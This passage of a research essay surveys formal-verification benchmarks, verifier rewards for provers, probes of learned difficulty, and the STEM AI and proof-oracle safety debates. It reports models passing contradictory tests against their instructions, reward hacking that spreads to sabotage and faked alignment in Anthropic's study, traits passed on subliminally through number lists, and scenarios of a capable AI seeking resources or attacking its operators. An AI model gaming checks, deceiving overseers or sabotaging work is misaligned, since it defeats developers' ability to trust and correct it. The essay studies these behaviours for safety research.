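| VERINA, OpenAI's o3, 2025 | 72.6% | 52.3% | 4.9% |
| CLEVER, best results in 2025 | 83.2% | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| CLEVER, best results in 2026, sound specifications only | – | 81.3% | 92.3% |
| Vericoding, 2025 | – | – | Lean 27%, Verus 44%, Dafny 82% |

The last column mixes two tasks. In VERINA, the model proves that a given program is correct, while in the other two it writes both the program and the proof. The vericoding figures count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it.

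The 2026 figures for CLEVER come from *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), which tested three newer AI agents on the benchmark. The agents also reported problems with the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of its 161 handwritten specifications wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings.

In 48 of the 80, the writers had made a recurring kind of mistake in Lean, such as writing "P and Q" where they meant "if P, then Q". If a program has to work only for positive inputs, a specification that requires "the input is positive and the result is correct" is impossible to satisfy, because no program can make its own input positive. Another 21 specifications were based on a misreading of the exercise. A further 13 were sound, but the exercise had other reasonable readings, and the agents' specifications never matched the reading chosen for CLEVER.

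A specification may be poor evidence of what its writers wanted, even when they were careful and the exercise was short. The agents proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the flawed specifications. Those programs may do what the exercises asked, but the proofs don't establish this.

### Useless programs that pass

Thakur and colleagues give an example from FVAPPS, an older collection whose specifications a language model wrote. The task is to find the smallest amount that secures every vote in an election where a candidate can pay voters or win them over through other voters. The formal specification requires only that the answer be at least zero, be no more than the cost of paying everyone, and equal zero in a few simple cases, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

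The example also shows the risk of inferring goals from names. A learner that took the word "voters" literally would conclude that somebody wanted to buy an election cheaply, when the author wanted a programming puzzle.

To estimate how common weak specifications are, Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. When a Dafny specification was weak, the models sometimes wrote a trivial program, which Bursuc and colleagues consider a correct response to the task as posed. A model can still write a sensible program when a trivial one would pass, so the 9% doesn't measure how many programs were useless.

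Bursuc and colleagues also tested whether models did better when given a plain-language description along with the formal specification. On VERINA's tasks, the description made no significant difference. In Dafny, for example, the models together solved 86.6% of the tasks with it and 87.3% without it. Knowing what a program is for seems to help models little in proving that it meets a specification someone else wrote.

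### Specifications from bug reports

Most of these tasks are exercises, but *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) starts from 500 real problems that people reported in widely used Python projects. In one report, a user of the graph-drawing library Matplotlib complained that part of a histogram was cut off. The formal specification requires the program to return the smallest box that contains every point of the graph. It captures the user's wish to see the whole histogram but doesn't mention a user or a histogram.

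A language model wrote the specifications, with access to the report, the project's tests and the accepted repair. Each specification then went through checks in which the repaired code had to satisfy it, the faulty code had to fail it, and other AI models tried to find a wrong program that satisfied it.

Writing such a specification from the report and the existing code alone is much harder. When Claude Opus 4.8 tried, only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by other models. The most common failure, in 42.5% of cases, was to describe some of the required behavior correctly and leave the rest unconstrained. Opus 4.8 repaired about 95% of the problems when it was given a correct specification, compared with 85% when it worked unaided and about the same share when it first wrote its own specification.

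Opus 4.8 was trained on a huge amount of human writing, yet it often can't work out from a complaint everything that needs to change. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because the specifications it received came from the accepted repair. Part of the improvement came from the specifications also showing which functions were involved.

This kind of specification is a condition on a program's inputs and outputs, so it can't express some goals, such as making code easier for other people to read, which is often why developers rename things. When Ma, Mikek and colleagues applied their method to 266 larger tasks, it failed completely on 22 of them. Most of those 22 were repairs that only renamed or moved code, and the others changed things such as internal data structures.

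### Verifiers as a source of reward

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a verifier's results as the reward. They used two sets of training tasks. People wrote the specifications for DafnyBench, which consists of textbook algorithms and small libraries, and a model wrote those for SWE-Proof. In the main task, the specification is the only information the model being trained gets about the program's purpose.

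A model could cheat by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what it should prove. The score for a submitted program is therefore

s = Ω − A − 3P + 2V,

where Ω is the weighted share of proof obligations met, from 0 to 1. A is 1 if the model changed the specification, P is 1 if it assumed something it should have proved, and V is 1 if the whole program passes honestly. The weights in Ω reflect the developers' priorities. Producing the right result counts four times as much as proving that the program eventually stops.

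Under the first sorting specification, the program that returns an empty list meets every obligation and leaves the specification unchanged, so it scores 1 + 2 = 3. A real sorting program also scores 3, but it is harder to write and prove correct, so more attempts at it would fail and training would probably favour the empty list. The penalties stop a model from changing the specification, but the reward gives it no reason to work out what the author intended.

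Training raised a 35-billion-parameter model's solve rate from 66.1% to 93.5% on unseen DafnyBench tasks and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof. In another experiment, the model also had to repair the original software, and the project's own tests checked the repair. After training, 88.1% of its formal programs passed the verifier, but only 72.5% of its repairs passed the tests. The verifier checks a formal model of the relevant behavior, so a proof can succeed while the repair fails.

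Other developers use models to write training specifications because human experts take so long. *Re:Form* (2025) cites an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to specify 50 beginner-level programs. For that paper, Yan, Che and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write specifications for about 20,000 Dafny functions, most of them translated from existing Python code. They then trained smaller models to write specifications for given code, with rewards based on the verifier's results.

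A specification that a model derives from code describes what the program does, which may differ from what its author wanted. If the program contains a bug, the specification may require the buggy behavior. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method still depends on people for the original Python code, the text the base models learned from, and the design of the reward.

### When tests contradict the instructions

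In this kind of training, a model is rewarded for passing the check even when the check differs from what people want. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured whether models follow the tests or the written description when they can see both and the two conflict. For *ImpossibleBench*, they altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the descriptions. They told models to follow the description and report any conflicting tests. A program can pass the altered tests only by violating these instructions, so the pass rate measures how often a model follows the tests instead.

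The results varied widely between tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the altered tests on 76% of one set of tasks from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of a set of short algorithmic problems.

The instructions also strongly affected how often GPT-5 passed the contradictory tests. On another version of the short problems, it passed them more than 85% of the time when the prompt told it to implement the description and not to modify the tests, but only 1% of the time when the prompt also told it to stop and explain any conflict. On the software projects, letting it hand a faulty task to a human reduced the rate from 54% to 9%.

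These models date from 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. But the effect of the wording suggests that GPT-5 often understood what the description required and passed the tests anyway. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about what people want. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the behavior came from training on automatic checks.

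### Shared wishes that nobody writes down

Specifications are weak evidence of people's taste. For example, one VERINA task is to remove the item at a given position from a list, which nobody would choose for its elegance. Outside exercises, people specify a program because they need it, so their choice of what to specify is evidence of a practical goal.

That evidence becomes more detailed as the software gets closer to real use. The median DafnyBench specification has 16 lines and two conditions on the result. In SWE-Proof the medians are 117 lines and eight conditions, and the specifications refer to project-specific concepts. This fits the trade-off that Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant described, in which more useful tasks tend to reveal more about people.

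Even a long specification leaves out what its author takes for granted. People rarely specify that a sorting program should finish within a human lifetime, or that a drug pump shouldn't sound its alarm for no reason. A learner that sees only specifications can discover where they differ, such as when one hospital sets its limit at 60 and another at 40, but it can't discover the wishes that almost everyone shares and leaves unwritten.

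## Whether a trained system picks up human goals from its questions

The claim that a prover "learns human goals" from its questions may mean that the statements contain information about those goals, that the trained network represents this information, or that the network acts on it. These are different claims because a prover can train on statements full of clues about people without storing any of them, and it can store clues that never affect what it does.

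### What it would take to establish each claim

Suppose a laboratory trains 20 provers from scratch on specifications for drug pumps. For each prover, a coin toss decides whether the specifications come from a sponsor who mainly wants safe pumps or one who mainly wants cheap ones. The specifications carry information about the sponsor's goal if someone who reads only them can name the sponsor more often than chance. Someone guessing would get 15 or more of the 20 right only about 2% of the time. If both sponsors would have written the same specifications, a prover can't learn from them which goal the sponsor had.

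Testing whether a prover represents the information usually involves a probe, which is a simple formula fitted to predict something from a network's activations (the numbers its layers compute while it handles an input). A successful probe can be misleading because a prover's activations while it processes the safety sponsor's specification will reflect that specification, whatever the prover learned earlier. A better test would give all 20 provers the same neutral statements and check whether a probe could still predict which sponsor had trained each one. If it could, that would show that training had changed the provers in ways that differ by sponsor.

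To test whether the provers act on the information, the laboratory could let each one choose between proving something about overdoses and proving something about costs. A prover might pick its sponsor's subject only because it is better at that subject, so the laboratory would have to check whether the prover still picked it when the other choice earned more reward. The laboratory could also alter the representation the probe had found and see whether the choice changed. These tests would hardly work on AlphaProof, because the matchmaker picks its problems.

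Experimenters can't randomly assign human nature as they can sponsors. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the resulting problem in 2021. One way to keep information about people out of a network is to train it against an adversary that tries to extract that information from the network's intermediate states. But because people are the same in every training run, a capable adversary may be able to produce the answers without using those states, in which case its success is not evidence about what the network contains. Limiting the adversary's prior information and computing power avoids this, but the adversary may then miss information that the network holds in a scrambled form.

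### What probes find in reasoning models

The closest measurements concern difficulty. How hard people find a problem depends partly on the people, so a network that represents this difficulty has a model of humans in a weak sense. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, with difficulty scores based on students' results. They fitted probes to language models' activations after the model had read a problem but before it wrote anything. Some probes predicted difficulty for the students, and others predicted how often the model itself would succeed. For comparison, the researchers also made both predictions from the words of the problem alone. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted order matches the real one and 0 means they are unrelated.

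| Prediction | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, from activations | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, from words | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| The model's own success, from activations | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| The model's own success, from words | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The second row shows that the statements contain much of the information, since a method that only weighs words can extract it. The first row shows that the models represent it in a form that is easier to extract.

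One objection is that difficulty may have little to do with people. A ten-step problem is harder than a two-step one for any solver, and AlphaProof's network estimates the number of remaining steps. The last two rows are partial evidence against this objection. If the probes were detecting difficulty for any solver, they should predict the model's own success about as well as they predict difficulty for people, and they don't. But GPT-OSS-20B fails less often when it reasons for longer, which leaves fewer failures to predict, and Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated its success rate from only five attempts per problem. For a prover trained from scratch, researchers could first account for the length of the shortest known proof, then test whether a probe still predicts which problems people find hard.

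Training on automatically checked answers doesn't seem to remove the signal of human difficulty from a model. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, probed 60 models and reached correlations of up to 0.88 on the same competition problems. They also tracked a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, during reinforcement learning on 8,890 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 64.7% to 76.2%, and the probes for human difficulty worked as well as before or better. Probes for a difficulty score based on language models' results got worse, by up to half in some layers. However, that score came from a different and easier set of problems, which may partly explain the contrast.

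The answer checker had no access to the students' results, so the model can't have learned about them directly from the checker. The experiment doesn't show that the model learned about them from the questions either. The model's activations already predicted human difficulty with a correlation of about 0.82 before this training, and its earlier training had included a great deal of human mathematics.

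Some evidence suggests that the representation affects behaviour. When Lugoloobi and Russell pushed the small model's activations in the "easy" direction, it wrote shorter answers, used more Python code and solved more problems. Pushing towards "hard" made its answers longer and mostly lowered its accuracy. In one example, the unaltered model repeated a meaningless word fragment until it ran out of space, while the altered one found the answer. But the direction may control how long the model writes, without involving any estimate of what students can do. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B reasons for longer on problems that people find hard, even when it solves them reliably, though that might be because those problems take more steps.

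*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar signal with probes fitted to Olympiad-style problems. The probes also placed primary-school arithmetic at the easy end.

Researchers have mostly studied models' taste by asking for their opinions instead of probing them. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared language models' ratings of how interesting problems are with those of online participants who had studied mathematics at college and those of Olympiad competitors. Many models broadly agreed with people about which problems are interesting, but they largely failed to reproduce how much people's ratings vary, and their reasons matched people's only weakly. A model can therefore predict people's average rating without representing much of the variation and reasoning behind it.

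All of these models were first trained on human text, and none of the studies tested for representations of human goals. The studies show that a model's representation of how difficult people find a problem can persist through training on checked answers, but not whether a prover could learn to represent that difficulty, or anything people want, from formal statements alone.

### Reasons to want the signal small

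By 2021, Scott Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. In a conversation with Rohin Shah that year, he said he was pessimistic about distinguishing a system that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. He thought that with 20 years of serious work, researchers might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. He therefore wanted to forbid all thoughts about people, a rule that inspectors might be able to enforce.

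Garrabrant's test is about what a system represents. He compared it to checking whether a credit-scoring network's last layer reveals applicants' race, though he said a test for human models would have to be much better. If a prover trained on drug-pump specifications had some harmless representation of patients, inspectors using such a test would find traces of people in a system that was behaving well and would have to decide how much to allow.

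Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people, but objected that avoiding such systems would mean giving up human feedback on their reasoning. Without that feedback, a system has to find its own way of reasoning, which may be hard to understand. Garrabrant accepted that this was a real risk and said he didn't know which of the two risks was larger. Verifier-filtered training carries the risk Shah described, because the kernel accepts any valid proof, however strange the reasoning behind it.

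Shah also doubted that a system would stay ignorant of people as it became more capable. He thought a system somewhat smarter than people, and trained only on science, would probably be safe, because it would need to understand people to act against them successfully. But a far more intelligent system with its own goals might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, and it could learn about people quickly. If so, keeping information about people out of the questions would only delay the problem. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on this approach forever.

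Shah and Garrabrant disagreed most about how useful it would be to avoid human models. Shah thought a plan based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one based on avoiding them. Garrabrant also thought his own approach was a long shot, but he considered every other plan unsatisfactory and wanted researchers to explore both. They agreed on one practical step, steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering and away from tasks such as sales and marketing.

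An audience member pointed out that a system could be dangerous without knowing anything specific to humans. Mathematics includes decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and a system that had learned about agents in general might attack whoever was running it, human or not. Garrabrant agreed that such reasoning was worrying, though less so than reasoning about people. Shah thought a system of this kind should probably be kept away from such reasoning. So even if tests found no information about people in a set of questions, the questions could still teach a prover about opponents.

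Christiano considered a narrower reason for hiding information about people. He worried that a system trained to answer questions honestly might instead learn to predict what a person would say, because both strategies score well in training. Without any information about people, it couldn't use the second strategy. But he thought some information would inevitably leak, since anything people make gives clues about how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. Formal problem statements are a good example. He thought a moderate amount of leakage might be fine, but he was uncomfortable with it.

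Christiano's broader objection was that safety would then depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable learner. Cryptographers prefer to rely on a secret key rather than on hiding how their system works, because opponents eventually find out how it works. Nobody can change human nature after a leak, as they could a key. Christiano preferred methods that would still work if the system had a good model of people, and said he might return to hiding information if other approaches failed.

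His specific worry applies less to a prover. A prover earns no reward for saying what a person would say, so predicting people wouldn't help it pass the kernel's check. The objection about secrecy does apply if anyone relies on the prover's ignorance to keep the prover safe.

Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a concrete proposal called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internals with tools to make sure that its computations stayed within those subjects. The hope is that a model without detailed information about people would be much worse at tricking them.

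Hubinger didn't think restricting the problems would be enough. Almost any goal gives a very capable system a reason to acquire resources, which can bring it into conflict with people. A model that considered only technical problems could also design a second model without that restriction. He therefore wanted developers either to prevent the model from pursuing goals internally at all, or to ensure that its only goal was to complete the task in front of it.

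AlphaProof doesn't meet Hubinger's conditions, because it first trained on a large amount of public code and mathematical text. Minimo comes much closer, since its only inputs are axioms, but it has proved only elementary theorems.

Researchers would like advanced AI to help them make later systems safe, but STEM AI is poorly suited to this because aligning AI with people requires thinking about people, which it must not do. Hubinger warned that STEM AI could speed up technology, including AI, without making the resulting AI any safer. One possible remedy was to use it for technical projects that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, though he was unsure how well that would work.

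### Reasons to think the signal is too small to help

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that a sufficiently restricted prover might be safe but that nobody could do much with it. He argues this in a dialogue where Alice proposes a series of machines that only answer questions, and Bob finds a flaw in each. She suggests sealing the machine in a chamber on the Moon and telling it nothing about humans, and Bob replies that it might deduce a lot from its own code. She then limits its answers to a few bits indicating which of two policies is better, and he replies that a hostile machine could use even those bits to steer the future.

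Alice ends up with a provability oracle. People choose a theorem in advance, the machine tries to prove it from Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and a checker outputs only 0 or 1. Thermite then destroys the apparatus. Bob agrees that this might work but says it is now useless. When Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, he asks how that would save the world.

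Bob argues that people rarely know which theorem they need. He says that if MIRI had owned the oracle throughout its history, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own work would be perhaps a week or a month ahead, because most of that work is thinking up the theorems. If Alice also let the machine suggest theorems, it could influence how people design AI, and the oracle would no longer be safe.

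Bob means useless for preventing a catastrophe, which is a demanding standard. A hospital with a correct specification would benefit from a proof that its pump never gives an overdose. But somebody has to write that specification, and the oracle can't help because it has no information about what the hospital wants. *Thoughts on Human Models* raises the similar difficulty of how to use a solution to theorem proving to produce a better future.

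A commenter on the forum LessWrong made much the same point in 2022, in a discussion of OpenAI's Lean prover. One participant had called the research harmful and urged OpenAI to stop. Another, citing STEM AI, answered that it was some of the best work on making AI more capable from a safety point of view. The commenter wasn't reassured, arguing that proofs and programs correspond closely, so a system that is good at mathematics may not be far from one that can write AI programs. The commenter also thought that the main difficulty in alignment is producing definitions and theorem statements, which a proof assistant doesn't help with.

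Someone replied that people who have proved many theorems sometimes become able to state good ones, and asked why language models should be different. Systems built since then to propose conjectures give this hope limited support. Minimo's longest theorem was about multiplying by the identity element, and the system that learned to score new concepts relied on a list of concepts people already valued. Results on software also suggest that writing specifications limits progress, since Claude Opus 4.8 was far better at meeting a correct SWE-Proof specification than at writing one.

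*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* was written to refute the claim that provers wouldn't help alignment at all. Its 20 suggestions include an encryption scheme that quantum computers can't break, an image generator that provably never copies its training images, and a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless, and honest". It also proposes defining an AI as aligned if simulations of all living humans, given unlimited time to study the world the AI created, would agree that the AI is aligned.

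The essay assumes that the oracle can turn an ordinary description into a formal statement. Several readers objected that this is the hard part and that a theorem prover normally receives statements that are already formal. The 20 suggestions vary greatly in how hard they are to formalize. One is to prove the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple rule for whole numbers that can be stated in a line or two of Lean. For the chatbot, someone would have to define "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" formally. The essay's author replied with an estimate that only two or three of the suggestions would be practical with the systems people are likely to build before AI far surpasses humans.

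These critics and Garrabrant could both be right, because helping people and manipulating them require different information. Training might give the pump prover enough information to reveal which sponsor had trained it, but too little for it to detect that a specification mistakenly omits any requirement for painkiller.

### A preference carried by lists of numbers

Experiments on language models show that training data can carry information that no human reader would notice. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. They took two copies of a model and made one, the teacher, express a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and the researchers trained the other copy, the student, on the results. Although the lists never mentioned cats, the student sometimes came to name cats as its favourite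 animal.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment under many conditions. In their main tests, they collected 10,000 lists from the teacher and discarded any with content other than three-digit numbers and separators. They trained the student with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The size of the correction depends on a setting called its rank. They then asked the student 50 questions, 100 times each, and counted how often it named the animal.

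The effect could be large, but it depended on the instructions the student received. The table shows results for wolves, which Qwen2.5-7B named 8.9% of the time before training. Each figure is the highest from eight ranks.

| Instructions during training | Questions asked with Qwen's instructions | With no instructions | With ChatGPT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
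| None | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |

The student picked up the trait strongly only when it had the same named identity in training and testing. The effect also depended on the LoRA rank: with Qwen's instructions, the student named wolves 1% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, so they consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that regularization, which limits how training can change a model, strengthens the effect. That fits the LoRA result, since LoRA also limits the change to a small correction.

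Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) lists several proposals. One is that raising the probability of one token also raises the probability of unrelated tokens. Another is that a few tokens where the teacher and student would have chosen differently carry the signal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a fixed shift in its activations, similar to the shift the instruction caused in the teacher.

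This subliminal learning experiment is a poor model of a prover learning from human questions. The signal was in the teacher's answers, and the questions were random. In verifier-filtered training, people supply the questions and the prover writes its own answers. The effect is also most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), and the people who pose problems share no weights with a prover. The student also had a concept of a wolf before it saw the numbers. A prover trained from scratch on formal statements has no such concept, so training has no preference about wolves to strengthen.

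The risk is greater when provers learn from other models' proofs, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and written reasoning. Goedel-Prover-V2 began by imitating another AI prover's proofs. The two provers came from different base models, which makes the effect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A later version of the experiment, called logit-linear selection, is closer to choosing questions. Researchers start with existing pairs of better and worse answers instead of text written by the teacher, and keep the pairs that best match the preferences of a model instructed to have the trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* applied this to four public collections with the instruction "You really love owls." In the largest collection, it kept only the top 5% of the pairs that matched those preferences. Choosing 5% of a collection can convey up to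 0.29 bits per item considered, so a choice from 100,000 items could convey about 29,000 bits.

Developers who use a language model to choose a prover's practice problems are also selecting from existing material, so they might pass on that model's preferences in a similar way. But the selection experiment used the same language model as teacher, selector and student, and the student trained on the selected answers. The experiment doesn't show that a prover would pick up anything from selected statements when it writes all the proofs itself.

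### The same reward with different wording

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports an experiment on how instructions affect what a model learns from a reward. The researchers gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheats worked. One cheat made the program exit early with a signal that the tests counted as success.

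The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in situations unrelated to those tests. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage research code. The researchers then changed one line of the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

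The tests rewarded the same behaviour in both cases, but the instructions described it differently, and this affected what the model did elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies may only hide this kind of misbehaviour, which then reappears in particular contexts. Still, the result suggests that even one sentence of a task's human wording can matter a great deal when an automatic check does all the grading.

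Developers should take this seriously for a prover built on a language model. Such a prover may receive instructions in ordinary language along with the formal statement, and its training text includes what people say about cheating and permission. The changed line probably worked because the model already associated cheating with other bad behaviour, and the new wording weakened that association.

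A prover trained from scratch has no such associations. Its statements don't describe any behaviour as allowed or forbidden, and renaming every variable wouldn't change what the kernel accepts. It might still learn to exploit a faulty checker, as NanoProof did with its first Lean interface, but nothing in its training would connect that exploit with deceiving anyone. The Anthropic result therefore gives little reason to expect it to misbehave elsewhere, or to think that the wording of its statements could teach it to behave well.
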